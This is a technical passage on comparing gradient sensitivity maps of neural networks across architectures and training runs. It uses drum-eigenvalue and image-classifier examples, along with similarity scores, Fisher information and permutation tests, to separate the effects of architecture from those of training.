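We compute only one raw gradient per eigenvalue for each network, however many changes we test. Every network gets a list of the same length, so we can compare the lists with the similarity scores used for maps of a shared input. The table gives the exact values for a rectangular drum 1.2 wide and 1 high, whose first two eigenvalues are 16.72 and 37.29.

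| Change | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Width increases by 0.01 | −0.114 | −0.457 |
| Height increases by 0.01 | −0.197 | −0.197 |
| Whole drum grows by 1% | −0.334 | −0.746 |
| Width grows by 1%, height shrinks by 1% | +0.060 | −0.351 |
| Drum moves sideways | 0 | 0 |

The fourth change is the most informative because the eigenvalues move in opposite directions, whereas a network that had learned only the effect of size would predict no change in either. The last change moves the drum, which alters all three image encodings, so a predicted change of zero is evidence that the network ignores position. With an encoding by side lengths, any network would predict zero change, because moving the drum doesn't alter the input.

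Zhao and Fogler tested enlargement this way by multiplying the input spectra by factors between 0.5 and 2.5 and measuring the area of the predicted drum. The correct area varies as the factor to the power −1, while the network's area varied as the power −0.93. The network therefore responded about 7% too weakly to changes of scale, which would have been hard to see in a raw map with a hundred bars.

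A bulge narrower than a pixel may hardly appear in an image, though it appears in a list of corner positions. It therefore helps to check whether J_φv is close to zero before interpreting a small directional derivative. Agreement on a few broad changes is also weak evidence of agreement on narrow ones, so the changes tested should include local movements at several places along the edge.

### Encodings without a derivative

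A mask that contains only zeros and ones stays the same until the edge crosses the centre of a pixel, and then jumps. Its Jacobian is zero almost everywhere, so the pulled-back gradient would be zero for every network. The remedy is to make a definite change, encode both versions of the object and compare the two predictions:

[g(φ(s + tv)) − g(φ(s − tv))] / 2t

Take a string of 50 pixels, each 0.02 wide. For a perfect network, comparing a string one pixel longer with a string one pixel shorter gives a slope of −19.76, close to the exact −19.74. Comparing the original string with only the longer one gives −19.16.

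Real networks need larger steps because prediction errors don't cancel reliably. If each prediction can be wrong by 0.1, or about 1%, a one-pixel step can make the slope wrong by 0.1/0.02 = 5. A five-pixel step reduces the possible error to 1, while the curvature of the true function shifts the result only to −20.14. Averaging results from slightly different grid positions also reduces the effect of individual pixels.

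Setting each pixel on the rim to the fraction of it that is covered makes the mask differentiable, except where an edge lies exactly on the line between two pixels. This works well if the network was trained on such masks. Otherwise, its response to fractions may have little to do with its response to real masks. De Villeroché and colleagues avoided the problem by training on a smoothed mask.

Other encodings have kinks instead of jumps. Ferré, Haut and Barros (2017) warn in *Learning molecular energies using localized graph kernels* that sorting the eigenvalues or entries of a Coulomb matrix introduces singularities into the model. One is the kink where two eigenvalues cross. The signed distance has a similar kink at a ridge. At a kink, we can calculate a separate slope for each direction of change and compare it with the true slope in that direction, because averaging the two slopes would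 hide the kink.

Sorting whole rows of a Coulomb matrix is worse, because two rows can swap places when their lengths become equal, which makes many entries jump at once. Keeping the order fixed gives a derivative on each side of the swap. The jump in the predicted energy is a separate error, because the true energy changes continuously. For randomly sorted matrices, Montavon and colleagues averaged the predictions over ten orderings. The gradients must be converted to gradients with respect to atomic positions before averaging, because the same matrix entry belongs to different pairs of atoms in different orderings.

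Some inputs cannot change by a small amount. Replacing a carbon atom with nitrogen raises the nuclear charge from 6 to 7, and no atom has a charge in between. A network's slope with respect to the charge describes the effect of a fractional change that no real atom can undergo, so the only meaningful comparison is between the predictions for the two complete molecules.

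## Comparing architectures that receive the same input

If two networks receive the same input, their maps have the same layout, so we can compare them entry by entry without conversion. De Villeroché and colleagues' convolutional model and DeepONet would be a good pair to compare, because their errors on drum masks were almost identical. But their maps could differ for reasons other than what the networks had learned about drums. The architecture itself affects every gradient, and two training runs of the same architecture can also produce different maps.

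### Marks that an architecture leaves on a map

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), has a slope of either 0 or 1. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function of its input and its gradient is constant. The gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. The small network from the backpropagation example, y = 0.5 max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 4 max(0, x₁ − x₂), divides the plane into four regions with the gradients (0, 0), (1, 0.5), (4, −4) and (5, −3.5). Moving from (1.49, 1.51) to (1.51, 1.49) raises its output only from 1.745 to 1.835, but the gradient jumps from (1, 0.5) to (5, −3.5).

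With a smooth unit, the gradient changes gradually instead of jumping. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is close to max(0, z) when β is large, but its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. With β = 10 and the same weights, the gradients at the two points are (2.80, −1.30) and (3.20, −1.70).

The jumps matter even for a very accurate network. Suppose a ReLU network predicts the first eigenvalue of a string, π²/L², exactly at lengths 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and is linear in between. Its predictions are within 1% of the true value over the whole range, but its slope is −23.2 just below L = 1 and −17.1 just above, while the true slope at L = 1 is −19.7. Adding units makes the jumps smaller without removing them.

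Convolutions can leave a grid pattern in the gradient. A convolution applies the same few weights at regularly spaced positions, and the spacing is its stride. If the weights are (a, b, c), the stride is 2 and the outputs are added up, every other input lies in two neighbouring windows and has gradient a + c. The inputs in between lie in only one window and have gradient b. With weights (1, 1, 1), the gradient away from the ends alternates between 2 and 1, whereas with stride 1 it would be 3 everywhere. Training can remove the pattern by making b equal to a + c, but the pattern has little effect on the loss if the inputs are smooth. In Ogure's smooth potentials, for example, gradient errors that alternate from point to point nearly cancel in the predicted level.

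Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and multiply each patch by the same matrix of weights before relating the patches to one another. If two patches affect the output in the same way, their pixels get the same pattern of derivatives. For example, if we apply weights 3 and 1 to each of two two-pixel patches and add the results, the gradient is 3, 1, 3, 1. In an image 224 pixels wide with patches 16 pixels wide, a pattern could repeat 14 times across the map and form a grid. How visible the grid is depends on the trained weights. We can test for it by shifting the drum one pixel, since the correct map moves with the drum while the grid stays in place.

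Some networks divide each input by its overall size before doing anything else, so that f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂f/∂x₂ + … = 0

The gradient therefore has no component along the input. For example, f = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) has the gradient (3/16, −1/16) at (1, 3), and the dot product of the two is 1 × 3/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0. At (2, 6) the output is the same, but the gradient is half as large. With such a network, a brighter copy of a photograph gets a fainter map.

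Subtracting the mean from each input has a similar effect, making the entries of the gradient sum to zero. For energy levels this would be a serious error, because the sensitivities of each level must sum to 1. A network that subtracts each potential's mean has to add it back to the predicted levels.

### Invariance and the maps of transformed inputs

Suppose that f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x, where T rearranges the pixels, as a quarter turn of a square image does. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x). For a rearrangement, Tᵀ reverses T, so

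∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x)

If turning an image leaves a network's output unchanged, the sensitivity map turns with the image. For example, let x₁ to x₄ be the pixels of a 2 × 2 image, read clockwise. A clockwise quarter turn shifts the pixel values by one place, which leaves f = x₁²x₂ + x₂²x₃ + x₃²x₄ + x₄²x₁ unchanged. The gradient of f is (4, 1, 4, 0) at the image (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 1, 4) at the turned image (0, 1, 2, 0), so it also shifts by one place. Turns by angles that aren't multiples of 90° require interpolation between pixels, so the rule holds only approximately for them.

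True eigenvalues obey the same rule, so the symmetry check on a level's map also works for potentials that are not symmetric. We mirror the potential, compute its map, mirror that map back and compare it with the original map. If a network fails the check, averaging its predictions for each potential and its mirror image gives a function that passes exactly, but its map may still be wrong.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn the rule into a score. They compute the cosine similarity between the map of the transformed input and the transformed map of the original, then average it over all the transformations. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two maps' lengths. For networks that are invariant to too many rearrangements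 to average over (far more than 10³²), they use a random sample instead.

On an exactly invariant network, the plain gradient always scores 1, but attribution methods may not. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a T-shirt image for which an invariant network gave exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, but the map from Gradient Shap, an attribution method, changed. They derive conditions under which such methods obey the rule, including a restriction on the baseline. For example, the function x₁x₂ stays the same when its inputs are swapped. With the baseline (1, 0), integrated gradients gives the shares (1.5, 4.5) at (2, 3). Swapping the inputs should swap the shares to (4.5, 1.5), but at (3, 2) they are (2, 4), because the baseline has different values for the two inputs.

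### Learned and built-in invariance

A network's architecture can guarantee that its output stays the same when the input is transformed, or the network can learn this invariance from transformed examples. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two kinds of network respond to the same pixels. The researchers trained five-layer networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using either quarter turns or three sideways shifts, and left out the 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. One version had built-in invariance, with weights shared between the transformed positions. Another was trained on randomly transformed images. A third was trained the same way, with an added penalty of ½|f(x) − f(Tx)|², where f(x) is the list of class scores for image x and Tx is the transformed image.

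Their saliency similarity is the average cosine similarity between the original image's map, m(x), and the transformed image's map after that map is turned or shifted back, T⁻¹m(Tx). The table shows averages over four training runs.

| Transformations | Network | Accuracy | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Transformed examples | 94.0% | 0.17 |
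| Quarter turns | Transformed examples and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Built-in invariance | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Transformed examples | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Transformed examples and penalty | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate for quarter turns, but the second responds to different pixels when the digit turns. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it learned a separate set of features for each orientation. The similarity of 0.95 is less informative, because they adjusted the strength of the penalty until the similarity reached at least that value.

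The figure of 0.17 may exaggerate the difference. The researchers used absolute integrated gradients rather than plain gradients, removed every value below 90% of each map's maximum, and slightly blurred the rest. For example, the maps (1, 0.85, 0.5) and (0.85, 1, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. After the removal, each has only one pixel left, and the similarity is 0 if those pixels are too far apart to overlap when blurred. Other results still support the conclusion. When a digit was rotated, the class scores of the networks without the penalty changed a lot, even though the predicted class usually stayed the same. When the researchers gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the learned invariance also broke down after a slight change, while the built-in invariance held.

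As a side effect, the penalty made the networks less sensitive in general, not just to turns or shifts, which matters when comparing the brightness of maps. Moskalev and colleagues measured overall sensitivity by the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the greatest factor by which a network stretches any small change to its input. This value was considerably lower in the penalised networks, for both kinds of transformation and for three forms of the penalty. One form divides by the size of the scores, so a network can't reduce that penalty just by shrinking all its scores.

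The paper's proof supports a weaker claim than these measurements do. It covers a linear network and shows only that the penalty can't increase the largest singular value. For example, a network that computes 3x₁ + x₂ can be penalised for any change in its output when the input switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Training on this penalty alone changes the function to 2x₁ + 2x₂. The largest singular value falls from 3.16 to 2.83, but the sensitivity to x₂ doubles, and raising both inputs together has the same effect as before. The general loss of sensitivity is therefore an experimental finding and might not occur in every network. In a network for energy levels, the loss would be easy to detect because the entries of each map would sum to less than 1.

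### Roughness and frequency

The Fourier transform splits a map into waves, from gradual changes across the whole map to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and gives the strength of each. For an input gradient, the strength of a wave is the derivative of the output with respect to the amount of that wave in the input. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo use it to measure a network's "Fourier-sensitivity". The gradient (3, 1, 3, 1) from the patch example has a strength of 4 along the constant pattern (½, ½, ½, ½) and 2 along the alternating pattern (½, −½, ½, −½). Adding a small amount of the alternating pattern to the input therefore raises the output by about twice that amount. The power of a wave is its squared strength, so 80% of the power is in the constant pattern and 20% in the alternating one.

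Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, summarise such a spectrum by its average frequency, weighted by power:

expected frequency = Σ ω S(ω)

Here S(ω) is the share of the power at frequency ω. The constant pattern has frequency 0 and the alternating pattern completes 2 cycles across the four pixels, so (3, 1, 3, 1) has an expected frequency of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The researchers convert pixel values to ranks before taking the Fourier transform so a few very large derivatives don't dominate.

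Their theory links the map's roughness to the architecture in two steps. If neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in the network's function produce high frequencies across its gradient. ReLU units produce more of these sharp changes than smoothed versions of ReLU do. The theory relies on an idealised description of neural networks, so the researchers also tested it by experiment.

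They trained simple convolutional networks on four image datasets, replacing ReLU with softplus and varying β. Averaged over ten runs, the expected frequency rose with β on every dataset. The table shows values for these networks on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, and for two larger networks on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. Each value is an average over 1,000 images, in the study's units.

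| Network | Method | Expected frequency | Change from the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| Convolutional, ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, softplus with β = 0.9 | Plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Convolutional, softplus with β = 0.9 | SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | Plain gradient | 0.263 | 0 |
| ResNet50 | GradCAM | 0.133 | 0.130 |
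| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | Plain gradient | 0.222 | 0 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | GradCAM | 0.181 | 0.041 |

After the units were changed, the network's plain gradient was smoother than the ReLU network's gradient with SmoothGrad. A method that smooths the map describes a slightly different function from the network, whereas the plain gradient of a smoother network still describes that network exactly. This is the trade-off in the paper's title. The researchers call the squared difference between the two functions' gradients the "explanation gap". However, they report the change in expected frequency, which can miss large differences. For example, a map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so a method that mirrored every map would appear to have no gap.

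Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy, such as 60% on Imagenette, to compare networks of similar skill. When they removed that limit, the networks with smoother units ended with lower accuracy, and the trend in roughness was less clear. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, greatly increased the high frequencies. Residual connections changed them slightly, and depth hardly at all.

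The theory did not hold for vision transformers. A transformer trained on Imagenette had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU units and 0.248 with GELU, a smooth alternative, although the theory predicted a lower frequency for GELU. The researchers suggest that transformers don't fit the idealised description. The comparison of ResNet50 with ViT-B16 also used only one ready-made network of each kind. Averaging over 1,000 images shows that the difference is stable from image to image, but not that it would remain if the networks were retrained.

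For eigenvalues, we know how rough a correct map should be. With zero potential, the exact map of energy level k is a constant plus a single wave with k cycles between the walls. If we leave out the constant and don't convert to ranks, the map's expected frequency is exactly k. A network whose tenth map has an expected frequency well below 10 is too smooth, even if the map looks clean. Smooth units don't guarantee accurate derivatives. Costa and colleagues found that their network with smooth units led to unphysical densities.

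### Scores for a pair of maps

Similarity scores differ in which changes to a map affect them. The table compares the map (1, 2, 5, 3) with four altered versions. "Correlation" is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean, and "relative difference" is the length of the difference between the maps divided by the length of the original map.

| Altered map | Cosine | Correlation | Rank correlation | Relative difference |
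|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: (2, 4, 10, 6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Raised by 3: (4, 5, 8, 6) | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Peak enlarged: (1, 2, 20, 3) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 240% |
| Moved one place: (3, 1, 2, 5) | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0 | 68% |

Only the relative difference shows that the second network is twice as sensitive. Rank correlation stays at 1 when the peak grows, which helps if a few extreme pixels would otherwise dominate. But on a mostly blank map, rank correlation depends largely on the order of near-zero values. Shifting a map by one position removes the correlation but leaves the power spectrum unchanged, so spectra can show that two maps are equally rough but not that they highlight the same places.

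Cosine similarity is misleading for energy levels because the correct maps have no negative entries. With zero potential, the exact maps of any two different levels have a cosine similarity of 2/3, so a network that returned the map of the wrong level would still appear largely right. Correlation is a better choice here because it is 0 between those two maps.

### Ranking directions instead of pixels

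A classifier with many classes has many maps, and comparing them one by one can be tedious. The Fisher information matrix combines them. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, define it at an input x as

F(x) = Σ p_c g_c g_cᵀ

The sum runs over the classes, p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and g_c is the gradient of its logarithm. A small change δ in the input changes the predicted probabilities by about ½δᵀFδ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The eigenvectors of F are directions in which the image can change, and a larger eigenvalue means the predictions respond more strongly to a change in that direction. These eigenvalues are unrelated to the drum eigenvalues that a network might predict.

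For a 256 × 256 pixel image, F has more than four billion entries. But with C classes, at most C − 1 of its eigenvalues are non-zero, and Sengupta and Anastasio compute them from a matrix with only C rows.

With two classes, the formula becomes

F = p₁p₂ ∇s ∇sᵀ

where s is the difference between the two class scores. Let s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ at an input where both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient of s is (3, 4), so F has the eigenvalue 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). In the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), the eigenvalue is 0. A step of 0.1 in the first direction should change the predictions by ½ × 6.25 × 0.01 = 0.0313, and the actual divergence is 0.0309. If one probability were 0.999, the eigenvalue would be only 0.025. For two classes, the matrix therefore contains the same information as the map of the score difference, together with the network's confidence. Two networks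 with identical maps can have very different eigenvalues because one is more confident.

Sengupta and Anastasio used the method to compare two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, trained to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The networks had similar precision (0.77 and 0.80) and recall (0.78 and 0.79). On example images, the sensitive part for VGG16 was concentrated near the borders of the heart, while for ResNet18 it was more spread out. The researchers caution that this difference does not show that either network uses more clinically appropriate features.

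Each of those maps is an average over ten training runs, which makes a spread-out map hard to interpret. If each ResNet18 run were sensitive to a different small region, the average would be spread out even though no single network's map was. The maps also show the part of the image that lies along the sensitive direction, rather than the direction itself. In a two-class network whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, the gradient has no component along the image, so the map would be blank however sensitive the network was.

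The same approach works for a network that predicts energy levels. If we treat each predicted level as the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ/σ², where J is the Jacobian. For the ten exact maps at zero potential, the largest eigenvalue is 21 times each of the other nine non-zero ones. The corresponding direction is the sum of the ten maps. A change in this direction raises the potential almost everywhere except near the walls, which raises all ten levels together. A score based on the leading direction alone would mostly measure whether a network had learned that raising the potential this way raises every level.

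The idea also applies to a hidden layer if J is the Jacobian of that layer's values. Berardino and colleagues (2017) called the directions with the largest and smallest eigenvalues "eigen-distortions". For image changes of equal size, the layer responds most to the first and least to the second. They added these distortions to photographs and measured how strong each had to be before people noticed it. If a layer resembles human vision, people should notice the first at a much lower strength than the second. The early layers of VGG16 matched human sensitivity better than the later ones. The method needs a layer with many values, because an output layer with ten values leaves thousands of directions tied at an eigenvalue of zero.

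### Activations that agree and sensitivities that differ

Researchers often compare hidden layers by their activations, the values that the layers compute for a set of images. A popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high if pairs of images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. But the activations on those images don't determine how the activations change between them. The sum and the sum of cubes from the five-pixel example would have identical activations on every image in their dataset, so they would be identical by any such score, although their gradients differ.

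Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compare sensitivities instead. They choose a set of directions in which an image can change, calculate JᵀJ for those directions at every image, and average the results into one matrix per network. To compare matrices A and B, they take the eigenvalues r₁ to r_k of A⁻¹B, which show how much more strongly one network responds than the other in k directions. After a small adjustment that keeps the matrices invertible, the score is

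exp(−√[((ln r₁)² + … + (ln r_k)²) / k])

If one of two networks is twice as sensitive as the other in the first of two directions, and both are equally sensitive in the second, the ratios are 4 and 1 and the score is 0.38. If one network is twice as sensitive in both directions, the score is 0.25. A second version of the score, which first divides each matrix by its total sensitivity, would give 1 in this case.

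In a basic test, the new sensitivity score was no better than CKA. The researchers trained ten small convolutional networks and matched each of eight layers in one network to the most similar layer in another. CKA found the corresponding layer 94.4% of the time, and the sensitivity score found it 93.8% of the time at best.

The comparison of architectures used ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. It went as follows:

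1. Take five networks of each kind and calculate their average sensitivity to a set of smooth distortions of the image.
2. Subtract one kind's matrix from the other's. The eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues are the distortions that best separate the two kinds.
3. Apply these distortions to new images and record how far each lowers the score margin of the correct class in the ten networks left out of the first step.

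The chosen distortions separated the two kinds by 1.10, compared with 0.43 for the best of a set of random distortions, 0.31 for distortions to which both kinds were sensitive, and 0.03 when the researchers shuffled the networks' labels in the first step. Because the last step used different training runs, the result can't be a peculiarity of the networks that supplied the distortions. The chosen distortions separated the two kinds more than the alternatives did in all ten ways of dividing the networks, but the reported p-value of about 0.001 probably overstates the evidence because all ten divisions reuse the same 20 networks. The two kinds also had different training procedures, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani attribute the difference to the architecture together with its usual training.

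In another test, the researchers kept the architecture fixed and compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks with three kinds of adversarially trained ones. The separations were 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14. Two of the adversarial methods showed almost no separation from each other (−0.01), so the procedure doesn't find a difference everywhere. These results are clear evidence that the training method changes sensitivity, but not that activations agree while sensitivities differ. When the researchers compared the networks directly, using two sensitivity scores and two versions of CKA, several of these measures already separated the training methods well.

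The best evidence that the two kinds of score can disagree comes from mice. The researchers used recordings of cells in the visual cortex, made while the animals saw striped patterns, and tried to identify the brain area of each recording from the most similar recording in another mouse. Sensitivity, corrected for noise in the responses, gave the right area 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% by chance. CKA was slightly better at the harder task of identifying depth within one area, at 48.3% compared with 46.6% for sensitivity.

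### Separating the architecture from the training run

Training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order, so two runs of the same architecture produce different functions with different gradients. A difference between the maps of two architectures is therefore evidence that architecture matters only if it exceeds the difference between runs of the same architecture. Suppose the maps from two runs of network A have an average correlation of 0.6, as do the maps from two runs of network B. A correlation of 0.3 between A's maps and B's would then be evidence that architecture matters, but 0.6 would not.

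To test this, we can subtract the average similarity between architectures from the average similarity within them. We then reassign the runs to two groups in every possible way, and the p-value is the fraction of groupings that give a difference at least as large. We have to reassign whole runs because the pairs are not independent. With three runs of each architecture there are only ten ways to form the groups, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With four runs of each there are 35 ways, and with five there are 126, which allows a p-value of 0.008. Adding more test images doesn't lower this minimum, because it depends only on the number of runs.

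The networks should also be about equally accurate. On the masks, De Villeroché and colleagues' model and DeepONet meet this condition on average, though we would still have to check each eigenvalue separately. FNO does not meet it, because its error is about three percentage points higher. Stopping the better network early, as Mehrpanah and colleagues did, equalises the accuracy but produces networks that nobody would use in practice. It is safer to compare the maps at several stages of training and see whether the difference persists.

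Untrained networks show how much of the difference exists before training. If a convolutional network and a transformer with random weights already differ in roughness as much as the trained ones do, the difference is weak evidence about what they learned. Adebayo and colleagues' test also uses random weights, but here they serve as a baseline for each architecture.

Finally, the inputs and scales must match. One network may take pixel values from 0 to 255 and another from 0 to 1, which makes their gradients differ by a factor of 255. Many classifiers also crop or resize the image first. We should therefore use the chain rule to take every derivative with respect to the same original image, and for the same output. For classifiers, the difference between the same two class scores is a better choice than a single score, because training can add the same arbitrary function to every score, and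 the difference cancels it.

For eigenvalues we can go further, because the exact sensitivity shows which network is wrong. Let g be the map from one run, ḡ the average map over all runs of an architecture, and t the exact map. Then

average of |g − t|² = |ḡ − t|² + average of |g − ḡ|²

The first term on the right is the error that all the runs share, and the second is the scatter between them. For example, suppose the exact value of one entry is 0.5. Three runs of one architecture give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three runs of another give 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. The first architecture has no shared error but a lot of scatter, so averaging several trained networks would improve its map. The second architecture has a shared error of 0.1, which averaging can't remove. A grid pattern from a stride would appear in the shared error if every run had it, whereas a fault in a single run would mostly appear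 in the scatter.

Where no exact map exists, a difference between maps can still suggest an experiment. In *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet50 trained on photographs repainted in random styles. The network did very well on a standard test of whether networks recognise objects by shape rather than texture, but SmoothGrad maps suggested that networks trained this way still respond mainly to local details, such as an owl's eye. To check this, Wen and colleagues showed networks an original photograph and two scrambled versions that kept its textures but not its overall shape, then measured how often the final layer singled out the original. The style-trained ResNet50 succeeded 52.6% of the time, an ordinary ResNet50 69.4%, and human observers 85.5%.

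In the same test, a vision transformer trained on labelled images did worse than the ordinary ResNet50, but one trained to fill in hidden parts of images reached 93.7%. Someone who compared only the second transformer with the ResNet50 might well have mistaken an effect of training for an effect of architecture.
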